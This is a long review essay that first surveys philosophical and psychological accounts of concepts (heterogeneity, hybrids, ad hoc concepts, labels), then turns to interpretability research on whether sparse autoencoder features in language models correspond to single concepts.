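1. The same stimulus activates both bodies of knowledge at about the same time, even if the person goes on to use only one.
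2. Each contributes something to the task, including the one that the person doesn't go on to use.
3. They become active together in most tasks that involve the category.

The two meanings of "bank" don't meet the second condition. Readers may briefly activate both the financial meaning and the riverside one, but the two compete, and settling on one blocks the other. Related senses can reinforce each other. In several experiments, people responded faster to words with many related senses than to words with few. If readers had to search through the senses one at a time, extra senses should have slowed them down.

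This is decent evidence that information can affect a task even if the person doesn't end up using it. But it comes from research on word senses, and Vicente and Martínez Manrique acknowledge that nobody had tested whether a prototype and a theory help each other in this way. They expect the two to behave like "rabbit" the animal and "rabbit" the meat, each of which makes the other easier to retrieve. However, one study found no such benefit between two related senses of "paper", as in "liberal paper" and "shredded paper", while another study with a different method got different results.

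Hybrid accounts also face a trade-off, as Vicente and Martínez Manrique themselves point out. The more tightly the parts work together, the less reason there is to think they are different kinds of thing. One of their examples, the Varying Abstraction Framework, shows the problem. In this model, a person divides the remembered members of a category into groups and stores the average of each group. Suppose she remembers three fish of one species, with lengths of 1, 2 and 9 centimeters. With one group, she stores 4 and behaves as if she had a prototype. With three groups, she stores every length and behaves as if she had exemplars. With two groups, she might store 1.5 and 9, which is between a prototype and a set of exemplars.

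Vicente and Martínez Manrique count this as a hybrid because the same stored structure can act as a prototype or as exemplars. It seems at least as natural to say that there is one kind of concept here, with more or less detail. That would count against Machery's distinction between prototypes and exemplars, but it wouldn't support the hybrid theory much either. This structure also leaves out theories, since an average of lengths doesn't include the fact that the fish hatch small and grow.

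### Several concepts that still belong together

The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf agrees with Machery that people have several concepts of the same category, but doesn't want psychologists to stop talking about concepts. In *The Plurality of Concepts* (2009), he argues that the same memory processes store, link and retrieve concepts of every kind. "Identity links" connect a person's concepts of cats, so she knows they are all about cats. If she remembers a particular cat and also has a theory of what makes cats ill, the link lets her apply the theory to that cat.

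One of Weiskopf's two arguments against hybrids is that people assemble thoughts in working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about, and everything someone knows about cats wouldn't fit there. Vicente and Martínez Manrique answer that a full prototype doesn't usually go into working memory either. People use a version with only the features that matter at the time, so the argument would also count against the concepts Weiskopf accepts.

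His other argument is harder to answer. If people only ever use part of a hybrid concept, that part seems enough to explain what they do, and adding that it belongs to a larger whole explains nothing more. This is why Vicente and Martínez Manrique need their second condition. If the unused parts affect how quickly or how well people do the task, the larger whole helps explain their performance. Otherwise, Weiskopf's account is simpler.

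Haimovici (2022) argues that the two sides are closer than they look. Both think that people can use each kind of knowledge independently, and that a special association marks the different kinds as representations of the same category. Their disagreement is about how to count concepts. This seems right for many hybrid accounts, but not for one that predicts effects from the parts of a concept that a person doesn't use.

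Machery and Weiskopf disagree mainly about whether "concept" picks out a scientific kind. Similarities in storage and retrieval don't show that it does, because Machery can reply that memories in general are stored and retrieved in similar ways. Identity links are more specific, but they show only that a person treats several representations as being about one thing. The representations could still have very little else in common.

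### Concepts assembled for the occasion

All of these accounts assume that people have fairly stable bodies of knowledge that they retrieve when needed. Barsalou denied this, as the previous section explained, and the psychologists Daniel Casasanto and Gary Lupyan go further, claiming that all concepts are ad hoc. As Rice (2014) explains in *Concepts as Pluralistic Hybrids*, they think that a person who uses a concept is bringing together, for that occasion, whatever remembered information the situation prompts. Casasanto and Lupyan accept that long-term memory contains a lot of information about dogs, but they don't think it comes in ready-made packages.

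*Flexible Conceptual Representations* (Truman and Kutas, 2024) reviews the evidence for views of this sort. When Barsalou asked people to define words such as "bird" twice, two weeks apart, their two definitions overlapped by only about 66%. In a 2002 study by Rolf Zwaan and colleagues, participants read a sentence about an eagle in the sky or in a nest, then saw a drawing of an eagle. They were quicker to confirm that the sentence had mentioned an eagle when the drawing showed its wings in the position the sentence implied.

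The 66% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because people don't write down everything that comes to mind. Machery can also accept the eagle result by treating it as a case of default knowledge adapted to the situation.

Machery adds that some well-known experiments don't test the claim. Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben found in 1983 that people judged cows and goats typical after reading about someone milking an animal, and horses and mules typical after reading about someone riding one. Machery points out that animals people milk and animals people ride are different categories. Barsalou found that people rate the typicality of birds differently when they imagine the point of view of someone from China, but that task requires them to set aside their own concept.

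A 2012 experiment by Eiling Yee and colleagues avoids these problems. Reading "emerald" made people faster to respond to "cucumber", which is also green, but only if they had already done a task that involved naming the colors of words. The task changed nothing about the category. This is awkward for Machery, because if people have any default knowledge about emeralds, it would presumably include their color. He could still say that the color became active in both groups, but too weakly to speed up the response to "cucumber" in the group that hadn't done the task.

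Machery draws on a 2006 brain-imaging study by Jill Weisberg and colleagues, who trained people to use unfamiliar tools and then scanned them while they did a visual matching task that required only information about the tools' shapes. Brain areas that store information about how tools move also became active. Machery takes this to mean that people retrieve some knowledge automatically, whether or not they need it. A defender of ad hoc concepts could answer that the sight of a tool was itself a cue, which participants had just learned to associate with the tool's movement.

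Truman and Kutas suggest replacing this debate with a different question: how likely each piece of information about a concept is to become active, and how strongly, rather than whether the concept has a core that always becomes active. They propose that people start from how salient a property usually is and update this based on context, roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes.

To illustrate how that might work with made-up numbers, suppose color matters in one of every four sentences about cherries, or odds of 1 to 3. A reader comes to a sentence about a woman whose lips show that she has been eating cherries. If a mention of lips is six times as likely when color matters as when it doesn't, the odds become 6 to 3, and the probability that color matters rises from 25% to 67%. For skunks, the probability that smell matters might start at 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. A context six times as likely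 when smell doesn't matter would lower the odds to 19 to 6, which is still 76%. So a property could come to mind in nearly every context without belonging to a fixed core.

If this is right, Machery's line between a concept and background knowledge is a cutoff on a continuous scale. Rice objects that any such cutoff would be arbitrary. That doesn't refute Machery, since a distinction can be useful without a sharp boundary, like the one between tall and short people. But the difference between concept and background knowledge would have to be large for most categories, and his examples, such as skunks and roofs, may be unusually clear.

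### Rice's pluralistic hybrids

Rice combines several of these ideas. He thinks people put together a concept for each occasion, usually from several kinds of knowledge. Someone choosing a puppy might combine a memory of her childhood spaniel with what she knows about typical dogs and the causes of hip problems. When she hears growling in a dark yard, she might put together a different mixture. Both mixtures are concepts of dogs, so she has more than one concept of dogs, and each is a hybrid.

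The main difference from Machery is when the combining happens. In Machery's picture, separate processes use the prototype, the exemplars and the theory, and the mind then has to reconcile their results. Rice thinks that the different kinds of knowledge come together first and that a single process then uses the mixture. (There may be several processes for categorization, but none is reserved for one kind of knowledge.)

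Rice's best evidence comes from the way people combine concepts. To think about a carpenter who went to Harvard, a person may use what she knows about typical carpenters, reason about why a Harvard graduate would take up carpentry, and remember one she has met. It's easier to explain how she arrives at a coherent picture if one process can use all of this at once. Machery already accepts that combining concepts works like this, so the open question is whether categorization and induction do too. Rice's evidence on those two mostly shows that people use several kinds of knowledge, which both sides believe.

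Rice can easily explain the evidence about water and tomatoes by saying that people may give different weights to the parts of one hybrid or may build two different hybrids. But an account this flexible can accommodate almost any pair of judgments. Rice does propose two tests that could count against his account.

One test uses response times. If Machery is right, using a second kind of knowledge should add a step in which the mind reconciles two results. Suppose that each piece of information takes 50 milliseconds to process and that reconciling takes another 200. Remembering a second dog would then add 50 milliseconds to a judgment based on one remembered dog. Adding a piece of causal knowledge instead would also take about 50 if Rice is right, but could take 250 if Machery is right. The two sources would have to agree, because conflicting evidence might slow down a single process as well,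 so the slow responses in Allen and Brooks's experiment with builders and diggers can't show which of them is right.

The other test uses brain damage. Machery's account implies that someone could lose the ability to categorize with one kind of knowledge and still do it with another. Rice says he knows of no such case, and expects that people who lose an ability will lose it for every kind of knowledge. The amnesia patients in the previous section come close to a counterexample, but they had trouble with recognition, not categorization.

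### Concepts as labels

The philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes a concept from the information it gives access to. Fisher uses lavender as an example in *Distinctively Human*, a commentary on Shea's book *Concepts at the Interface*. Someone can infer from "lavender is a purple plant" that some plants are purple without thinking about anything else she knows about lavender. But if she is deciding whether to plant it by her front door, the same concept lets her imagine how it would look there, imagine the sound of the bees, and remember that it grows well in a south-facing spot.

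In the passage that Fisher quotes, Shea calls a concept a "working memory label". People can combine the label with others without using the information behind it, or they can use it to retrieve that information, which several systems in the mind store in their own ways. This answers Weiskopf's worry about working memory, since only the label and whatever information the person needs at the time have to fit in it. The information can also vary a great deal from one occasion to the next while the label stays the same.

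In 2010, Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence proposed a view similar to Shea's, that different bodies of knowledge belong to the same concept because the mind attaches them to the same symbol. Their account doesn't require the bodies of knowledge to activate one another, so a shared symbol alone wouldn't satisfy Vicente and Martínez Manrique.

Machery could accept such a label and keep most of his view. Shea's label is closer to what philosophers mean by a concept than to the bodies of knowledge that psychologists study, and the information behind it could still be as heterogeneous as Machery claims. Shea is also flexible about the word "concept". In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, he treats it as a theoretical term that people can define in several ways, and he leaves open whether there is a natural kind close to what it describes.

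Whether people have such a label is still a factual question, and the shared word "lavender" doesn't answer it. Weiskopf's identity links could also let a person recognize that a scent and a fact about soil concern the same plant. Damage should affect the two differently, because losing a single label would stop a person from using any of her knowledge of lavender in deliberate thought, while losing one identity link would leave other routes to that knowledge.

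### What damage and dissociations can show

Machery admits that researchers disagree about what dissociations prove. In *Defending the concept of “concepts”*, another of the 2010 commentaries, Hayes and Kearney criticize the use of dissociations as evidence for heterogeneity and emphasize that the different kinds of knowledge interact. Hayes and colleagues had earlier found that children's existing beliefs about a category affect how they learn from new examples of it, so an exemplar may contain some theory from the start.

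A dissociation in only one direction is hard to interpret. Blurred memories alone might explain the pattern in Knowlton and Squire's amnesia patients, but they couldn't easily explain the reverse, in which a patient could recognize the individual dogs she had met but couldn't tell new dogs from cats.

Other patients have lost some knowledge about a thing and kept the rest. Truman and Kutas describe a patient of Anna Basso and colleagues who had trouble with living things. The patient struggled to say whether a camel has a hump or a smooth back, but could correctly say whether camels live in Italy. So people don't store everything they know about camels as an indivisible unit. But this doesn't support Machery's particular division, because having a hump and living outside Italy are both typical of camels and could both be part of a prototype. The damage seems to separate visual knowledge from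 other knowledge, which is equally consistent with a hybrid that has parts and with a label that has several stores behind it.

David Danks, also in a commentary on the précis, challenges the behavioral evidence. He proved that psychologists can rewrite prototype, exemplar and causal theories of concepts as graphical models, which represent features as points and the relationships between them as lines. In a causal theory of dogs, the lines might be arrows from causes to effects, while in the models for some prototypes they have no direction. For every concept of each type, some graphical model would produce the same behavior. Danks concludes that the three types may be special cases of one kind of concept.

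Danks's proof shows that behavior alone can't force psychologists to accept three basic kinds. But special cases of a shared mathematical framework can still differ greatly, and Machery could say that those differences are what matter for predicting what people will do. Danks's claim also covers only behavior, so evidence from brain damage could still show that people store or process the special cases separately.

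Couchman and colleagues accept that there may be several processes. They compare concepts to a Swiss Army knife whose many blades share the purpose of grouping things in a way that reflects the world. That shared purpose is a reason to study the processes together, but it doesn't show that findings about one will be true of another.

### Could concepts be a natural kind after all?

Löhr (2023), in *Are concepts a natural kind?*, sees no good reason for Machery to count only default knowledge as part of a concept, since psychologists can explain categorization with knowledge that comes to mind only in some contexts. If psychologists drop this restriction, they may find that concepts have something important in common.

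Löhr thinks they do. According to him, people recognize a typical dog quickly because the right information is available at the right moment. Someone could believe that barking animals are cats and still classify dogs like everyone else, as long as that belief never came to mind when she met a dog. So he thinks psychologists should group concepts by how memory organizes and connects information, and pay less attention to whether the information is about typical features, particular animals or causes.

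His other argument is that people can bring their beliefs about a thing together when they stop to think. Someone may call tomatoes vegetables in the supermarket and fruit in a biology class, then decide on reflection that they are fruit that shops keep with the vegetables. She would never bring her beliefs about gold and water together like this. Löhr infers that her beliefs about tomatoes were connected all along, even if she didn't notice it under time pressure. He concludes only that Machery hasn't given psychologists enough reason to drop the term "concept".

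It's doubtful that deliberation reveals what was already there. A detective may realize after much thought that the gardener and the thief are the same man, but until then she had two separate files on him. Thinking may have created the connection in the tomato case too. Löhr's argument about availability is also incomplete. It matters that typical features become available quickly and rare ones don't, and the content of a person's knowledge partly explains this difference. Members of a scientific kind in Machery's sense must also share many properties, and Löhr offers mainly one.

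*Concepts*, a commentary on the work of the philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi, mentions another way to unify concepts. On Khalidi's approach, a young child's prototype of living things counts as a concept partly because of its history and surroundings, and *Concepts* gives the example of the child's place in a language community. This might justify keeping the word "concept", but it wouldn't help much to predict how quickly the child will recognize a penguin as alive.

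### What each account predicts

The accounts disagree most clearly about whether anything stays the same across contexts, and about what happens when people use one kind of knowledge without needing the others. Only Rice makes an explicit prediction about selective damage to prototypes, exemplars or theories, so most entries in that column are inferences from the rest of each account. "Common label" means a mental symbol, separate from the word for a category, that connects a person's knowledge of that category.

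| Account | Does a stable core persist across contexts? | Do people retrieve the kinds of knowledge together? | Can damage affect one kind and spare the others? | Is there a common label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heterogeneity (Machery) | Yes, a separate one for each kind of concept | Sometimes, when a task triggers several processes | Yes | Not required |
| Hybrid with functional stable coactivation | Yes, one core with several parts | Yes, though people go on to use only some of it | Possibly, but tasks that use the other parts should suffer too | Not required, though the word gives access to all the parts |
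| Pluralism (Weiskopf) | Yes, one for each concept | Not usually; the task determines which concept people use | Yes | No, identity links do this job |
| Ad hoc concepts (Barsalou, Casasanto and Lupyan) | No, though some information comes up very often | Only if the context calls for it | Leaves this open | No, words act as cues |
| Pluralistic hybrids | No | Usually, in mixtures that vary | No, people should lose an ability for all kinds of knowledge | Not required; links in long-term memory are enough |
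| Concepts as labels | The label persists, while the information varies | Only as needed | Yes, if separate systems store them | Yes |
| Functional integration (Löhr) | Not required | Not always at first, but they come together when people deliberate | Leaves this open | Not required |

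## Does one feature respond to one concept?

The best evidence that a feature can stand for a single thing comes from the latent that Anthropic's researchers amplified to make a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active at a token. The bridge latent came from the largest SAE.

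### Testing the Golden Gate Bridge latent

Labeling a latent "Golden Gate Bridge" implies three things that researchers can test separately. The latent should be active only on text about the bridge (specificity). It should be active on all such text (sensitivity). Changing the latent should also change the model's output in ways related to the bridge.

To test specificity, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the label fitted about a thousand of the latent's activations, from 0 (the label was unrelated to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identified the words that activated the latent). The strongest activations all fitted the label well. Weaker ones fitted it less well, and included text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere.

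The researchers tested sensitivity only informally. They gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. In each language, the bridge latent had the highest average activation of all the latents. But the first sentence of an encyclopedia article names its subject, so this test doesn't show how the latent responds to indirect descriptions. The latent also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text. The researchers say sensitivity is hard to measure, because it's difficult to produce an unbiased sample of texts about a concept and because a latent might stand for something narrower than its label.

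To test the causal effect, they set the latent to ten times its normal maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had chosen the label by looking only at texts that activate the latent, so the latent's effect on unrelated conversations is independent evidence for the label. But because ten times the maximum is far outside the normal range, the experiment is weak evidence about what a faint activation contributes to ordinary text.

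These researchers also compared latents with neurons. For 82% of the latents they sampled from the smallest SAE, no neuron in the earlier layers correlated above 0.3 with the latent. In random samples of 100 each, the latents were on average easier to explain than the neurons. The researchers chose the four latents they examined most closely, including the one for the bridge, for their straightforward interpretations rather than at random.

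### Do languages share features?

Since 2024, researchers have found more evidence that models reuse features across languages. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes its answers. They reported that asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese activated the same core features for smallness and for opposites. These features then activated one for largeness, and the model expressed that concept in the language of the question. Larger models shared more features between languages than smaller ones did.

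*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models retrained on different mixtures of languages formed shared representations even when the mixture had no English or no dominant language. This makes it less likely that shared features can generally be explained as English features, with the model translating everything into English first. Language-specific features mattered mainly in the final layers, where changing a few of them switched the language of the output.

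The sharing is far from complete. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compares the latents that two sentences activate in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, by dividing the number active for both sentences by the number active for at least one. The same sentence in Serbian and Russian, written in the same script, scored 0.50 on average, while two paraphrases in one language scored 0.63. If each sentence activated 100 latents, changing the language would replace about 33 of them, and paraphrasing within one language would still replace about 23.

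Some latents that are active across languages respond to the form of a text rather than to concepts like dogs or bridges. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the latents that were most consistently active, in at least four of six languages, just before a model gave its answer to a problem. They responded to punctuation, to the start of a reasoning step, and to the word that introduces an answer, such as "is" in English or "ist" in German. Other latents are specific to one language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) finds them mostly in the middle and late layers and reports that they affect which language the model writes in.

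A latent that appears in several languages also needn't have the same function in each. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies between 45 and 206 latents in Gemma 3 that were consistently involved in translation for each combination of text and prompt language. Only 22 appeared in all four combinations, and the paper's title implies that even these shouldn't be treated as translation features without testing their effects.

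### The argument that features unify

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use the bridge latent to argue that language models have a basic kind of conceptual understanding. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. A model encounters the same thing under countless descriptions. The Golden Gate Bridge might appear by name, as an orange bridge in San Francisco, in a hundred languages, or in a photograph.
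2. To predict what comes next, it helps to recognize that all of these are about the same thing.
3. Training therefore rewards a model for developing an internal state to which it can connect all of them.
4. Researchers have found such states, and changing them changes what the model writes.

They conclude that the model has grasped the connection between the bridge's different appearances by representing them with one feature. They call this ability to track one thing across different encounters "same-tracking", a term from the philosopher Ruth Millikan.

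The fourth step is weaker than they suggest. They say the latent responds reliably to different references to the bridge, but the evidence was the small Wikipedia check and a few other examples. They do acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether SAEs find features that the model itself uses.

The third step also allows features that don't match human concepts. As Beckmann and Queloz point out, a model learns to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only if this improves its predictions. By the same reasoning, it will group things together whenever that helps, whether or not people have a word for the group. Training doesn't require a single state either, since several states that each cover some of the descriptions might predict just as well. (They argue that models often do use several mechanisms in parallel for one task.)

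If the argument succeeds for the bridge, the latent would resemble the mental label in Shea's account of concepts, which connects a person's knowledge of a thing without containing it. The latent would show that the model treats "the orange bridge in San Francisco" and "金門大橋" as references to the same thing, but the model's knowledge of the bridge could still be of several kinds. Machery could therefore accept a unifying feature and still expect the knowledge it connects to be heterogeneous.

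### Why labels look tidy

Researchers still usually decide what a latent means by looking at the texts that activate it most. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) states the working hypothesis that each latent responds to one interpretable condition, and gives this as the way to check it. In *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026), GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote each label after seeing only the ten most activating passages and ten random ones that didn't activate the latent. (That SAE had learned from numerical summaries of the passages, not from the reasoning model's activations.)

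This procedure is biased towards labels that name a single concept, because the top examples can all share something that most of the others lack. Suppose a latent is active at 1,000 tokens. At 50 of them its value is 10, and all 50 concern the Golden Gate Bridge. At the other 950 its value is 1, and 95 of these concern the bridge. The top 20 examples are all about the bridge, but only 145 of the 1,000 tokens (14.5%) are. If we weight each token by the latent's value, the share is 595/1,450, or 41%.

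*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* applies this objection to the bridge latent, claiming that most of its activations are irrelevant to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already responded to the general objection by arguing that very weak activations don't mean much and that the largest ones affect the model's behavior the most. Setting a latent's small activations to zero can make it more specific without making the SAE much worse at reconstructing the model's activations. Some newer SAEs have a built-in threshold that does this.

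Discarding weak activations isn't always safe, though. In the discussion of *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, one commenter imagines a later feature that combines the bridge latent with a latent for positive sentiment. Someone who understands only the bridge latent's strong activations will understand the later feature only when the bridge latent is strongly active. In the made-up example, the weak activations also add up to almost twice as much as the strong ones (950 against 500). Researchers would have to test whether the model uses the weak activations.

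Labels can also be too narrow. Templeton and colleagues studied another latent that was active on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in Python code. That example alone might have led a researcher to label it "typos". The latent was active on the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so "typos in code" would have been a better label. That label would have been too narrow, though, because the latent was also active when code divided by zero or passed text to a function that expected a number. The researchers settled on "errors in code" after writing new examples that could have proved the earlier labels wrong. Automated labeling often doesn't include this kind of test.

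The texts that researchers happen to use can also mislead them. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021) examined an early language model from Google. The sentences that most activated a given neuron often shared an obvious theme, but the same neuron seemed to have a different theme when the researchers switched to another collection of text. They found the same effect for directions combining several neurons. This was partly because each collection covered only a small portion of the sentences people could write.

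Suppose a unit responds to lists. Its top examples would all be lists of ingredients in a collection of recipes, and lists of obligations in a collection of contracts. Researchers who used only one collection would give the unit too narrow a label, and those who compared the two might conclude that it had two unrelated meanings. BERT is now an old model, but the preprint of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) cites the BERT study's finding as a limitation of any method that relies on top examples from one collection.

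### Allowing a unit several labels

If researchers ask for one label, they will get one, even for a unit that responds to several unrelated things. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, developed a method that gives each unit five labels instead. It works in three steps:

1. Collect 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of the unit's activations, spread across that range so that they aren't all from the very top.
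2. Convert each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning, and sort these vectors into five clusters.
3. Show a language model the 20 most active excerpts from each cluster and ask for a short description of what they have in common.

To score a label, the researchers have a language model write ten texts that include the concept the label names. They average the unit's activation over each of these texts and over each of 1,000 random texts, then pair every text about the concept with every random one. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the text about the concept has the higher average. They applied the method to about 60 units from each of four models. The units were neurons in OpenAI's GPT-2 XL and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and SAE latents in GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma 2. The last column gives the best result from other methods, which give each unit one label.

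| Units | Best of PRISM's five labels | Average of PRISM's five labels | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-2 Small latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

For GPT-2 XL, the rise from 0.64 to 0.85 is not enough to show that single labels leave a lot out, because the best of five labels will tend to beat a single label even if all five are guesses. In the preprint of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, the researchers measured this effect by giving each neuron five labels that belonged to other neurons. The average score was 0.52, and the best of the five averaged 0.65. The fair comparison for 0.85 is therefore 0.65, which still leaves a substantial improvement.

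The preprint also reports scores for excerpts from other parts of the activation range. The best label scored 0.85 on excerpts from the top quarter of activations, the same as on the top 1%, but 0.69 on excerpts from the bottom quarter, hardly better than borrowed labels. So people can describe what strongly activates these neurons much better than what weakly activates them.

PRISM didn't improve on other methods for SAE latents, possibly because the latents respond to fewer things, so extra labels would add nothing. Consistent with this, the five labels for a Gemma latent were more alike than those for units in the other models. For one latent, all five were about time. But if so, a single label should predict a latent's activity well, and the best method reached only 0.62.

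The scoring may partly explain why the Gemma labels averaged 0.43, which is worse than chance. In the formula that Kopf and colleagues give, a text about the concept counts as a success only if it activates the unit more than a random text does, so a tie counts as a failure. A latent that doesn't activate on either text produces a tie, and one that never activated would have an AUROC of 0 instead of the usual 0.5. Neurons rarely produce exact ties, so the formula makes latents look worse by comparison. It's therefore risky to conclude from these scores, as the researchers do, that neurons yield more reliable interpretations than latents.

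Five different labels also don't prove that a unit has five meanings, because PRISM always makes five clusters, whether or not the excerpts fall into natural groups. It estimates how mixed a unit is from how similar the labels are. Seven people who labeled clusters for eight units largely agreed with these estimates. On a scale where lower means more mixed, they rated one mixed neuron 0.40 on average, and PRISM scored it 0.38. This shows that the score matches people's sense of which labels belong together, but the model might group things differently.

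### The strong feature hypothesis

Even if every latent had an accurate label, the labels might describe only part of what the model does. In 2024, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued against what he called the strong feature hypothesis. It combines the strong linear representation hypothesis, that the model represents everything as directions, with the assumption that each direction has one meaning that people can understand on its own. If both were true, a long enough list of labeled features would completely describe the model. Smith suspected that many researchers would hesitate to defend this openly, but he thought some of their plans depended on it, such as making a model safe by checking every one of its features.

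Smith doubts that there are simple concepts for features to match. If "dog" is a simple concept, for example, it is unclear whether "greyhound" is one too, and whether a model should have a feature for each or represent one as a variation of the other. He sees no reason to expect the world to divide into concepts in just one way.

He also points out that a direction could have a clear function without standing for anything in the text. A computer program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter to track the repetitions, but someone who saw only the program's inputs and outputs would struggle to explain the counter. If a language model has similar internal variables, looking at top-activating texts is the wrong way to find their meaning. Smith found a milder version of this problem when he studied how small models match verbs to nouns. Some latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular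 or plural, but their top examples suggested something more specific.

His most fundamental objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without representing it explicitly. For example, a chess program may prefer one move to another because it has searched through thousands of possible continuations. Its preference depends on the whole search, and the program may not represent the reason in any single place. Nor can all knowledge be represented explicitly. If a player could follow the rule for moving a knight only by consulting an inner statement of it, they would need some further ability to understand that statement.

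Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. They took this as a sign that the model has many more features than they had discovered. That follows only if the model needs a separate feature for every borough it knows. As they note, a model could instead pick out New York City by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with a feature for places in New York State.

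The easiest reply to Smith is to stop claiming that everything in the model consists of features like the bridge latent. That latent can be a good feature for the bridge even if much of the model is not made of such features. Smith agrees, and he thinks researchers have good evidence that models represent many things as directions. This reply is enough for someone who wants to find a feature for deception, but not for someone who wants to be sure of having found every dangerous feature.

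A more ambitious reply is that we should expect directions wherever a model combines ideas and makes decisions. If the model has to choose between two options, and a flat boundary separates the activations that lead to each, the direction perpendicular to that boundary carries the decision. If it has to combine ideas freely, such as any color with any shape, giving each idea its own direction keeps them from getting mixed up. Smith finds such arguments reasonable but thinks only experiments can settle how much of a model works this way.

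Others have replied that the two hypotheses Smith criticizes are hard to tell apart in practice. When researchers can't interpret part of a model, the model could be using no directions there, or using directions that don't correspond to human concepts. Smith answers that a mechanism with a clear function that researchers couldn't describe in terms of directions would count against the linear hypothesis. He cites evidence that some features need more than one dimension. He later wrote that he had been too cautious and should have called the strong feature hypothesis wrong.

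### Several meanings, or one without a name?

A unit that doesn't fit any short English label might represent several concepts, or one concept that English has no word for. We can't tell which from the label alone, because "or" can join any collection into a single description. For example, a unit that is active for dogs and for invoices can be described as active for "dogs or invoices".

Two tests can help show whether a feature responds to one concept. The first is whether a single description lets us correctly predict cases that weren't used to write it. The second is whether the rest of the model processes all the cases the same way. The one-number code from earlier, which stores dogs as positive values and invoices as negative ones, is one unit with two contents, because later neurons separate the two and could use them for different purposes.

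The latent for errors in code does well on both tests. The description "errors in code" covers very different mistakes. When Templeton and colleagues raised the latent on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they set it far below zero on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the mistake. They also found a latent for functions that add numbers. It was active on the name "bar" when the code defined "bar" as addition, and also when "bar" called another function that added. It was inactive when "bar" multiplied. Raising it made the model answer 3 instead of 2 when asked to run code that multiplied 1 by 2. "Function that ends up adding its inputs" is clearly one content, even though English has no single word for it.

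The latent that Templeton and colleagues labeled "transit infrastructure" is a less certain case. It responded to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes, and weakly to instructions about which holes to put mechanical parts through. The label doesn't fit the wormholes or the instructions very well. "A way through or across something" fits all the examples, but if that description is right, the latent should also respond somewhat to mountain passes and blood vessels. If it didn't respond to those, the broader description would be wrong and the weak activations might be noise.

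Neurons more often have unrelated contents. The small-model neuron described earlier activates on academic citations, Korean text and other inputs that no plausible description unites. A GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning is harder to judge. According to Kopf and colleagues, it responds to quantities and periods of time, to personal experiences or opinions, and to indefinite articles. Quantities and articles might belong together, since "three" and "a" both come before a noun and indicate how many. Personal experiences don't fit this pattern, so the neuron probably has at least two contents. To be more certain, researchers would need to find out whether later layers use the neuron differently in those contexts.

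The weak activations of the Golden Gate Bridge latent allow for a third possibility, that the latent stands for a single concept that applies by degrees. Templeton and colleagues suggest that it may respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related things, although they also consider interference from overlapping directions, flaws in the SAE and a slightly wrong label. A graded response would resemble typicality in people, who recognize a robin as a bird more readily than they do a penguin. The latent should then activate more strongly on things that are more like the bridge, so more on another red suspension bridge than on Alcatraz, and more on Alcatraz than on the Eiffel Tower. Interference should also produce weak activations on unrelated subjects, wherever another feature's direction overlaps with the latent's.

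## Does one concept have one feature?

A latent that responds only to dogs may not activate on some dogs, because other latents cover the rest. Researchers noticed this pattern, called feature splitting, when they compared SAEs of different sizes. In a smaller SAE, Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a format that writes computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, three latents covered the same kind of text: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII.

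Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied splitting on the task of identifying a word's first letter, where answers are easy to check. They used Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. One of these SAEs had separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and words starting with a capital "L". To find such cases automatically, they trained a probe on the most useful latent, then on the two most useful, and so on. They counted a split if one more latent clearly improved the probe. Splits were more common in SAEs with fewer latents active at a time.

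Splitting like this does little harm, since anyone who wants to know whether a word starts with L can check both latents. But the number of latents isn't a count of the model's own features, because the same activations can yield one latent or three, depending on the size of the SAE.

### Absorption

Chanin and colleagues also found a less visible problem in an early layer of Gemma 2, where one latent seemed to mean "starts with S". It detected S-words well, scoring 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how many S-words it catches with how often it is right when it activates. But it did not activate on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe classified it correctly. A different latent, for the word "short" itself, activated instead.

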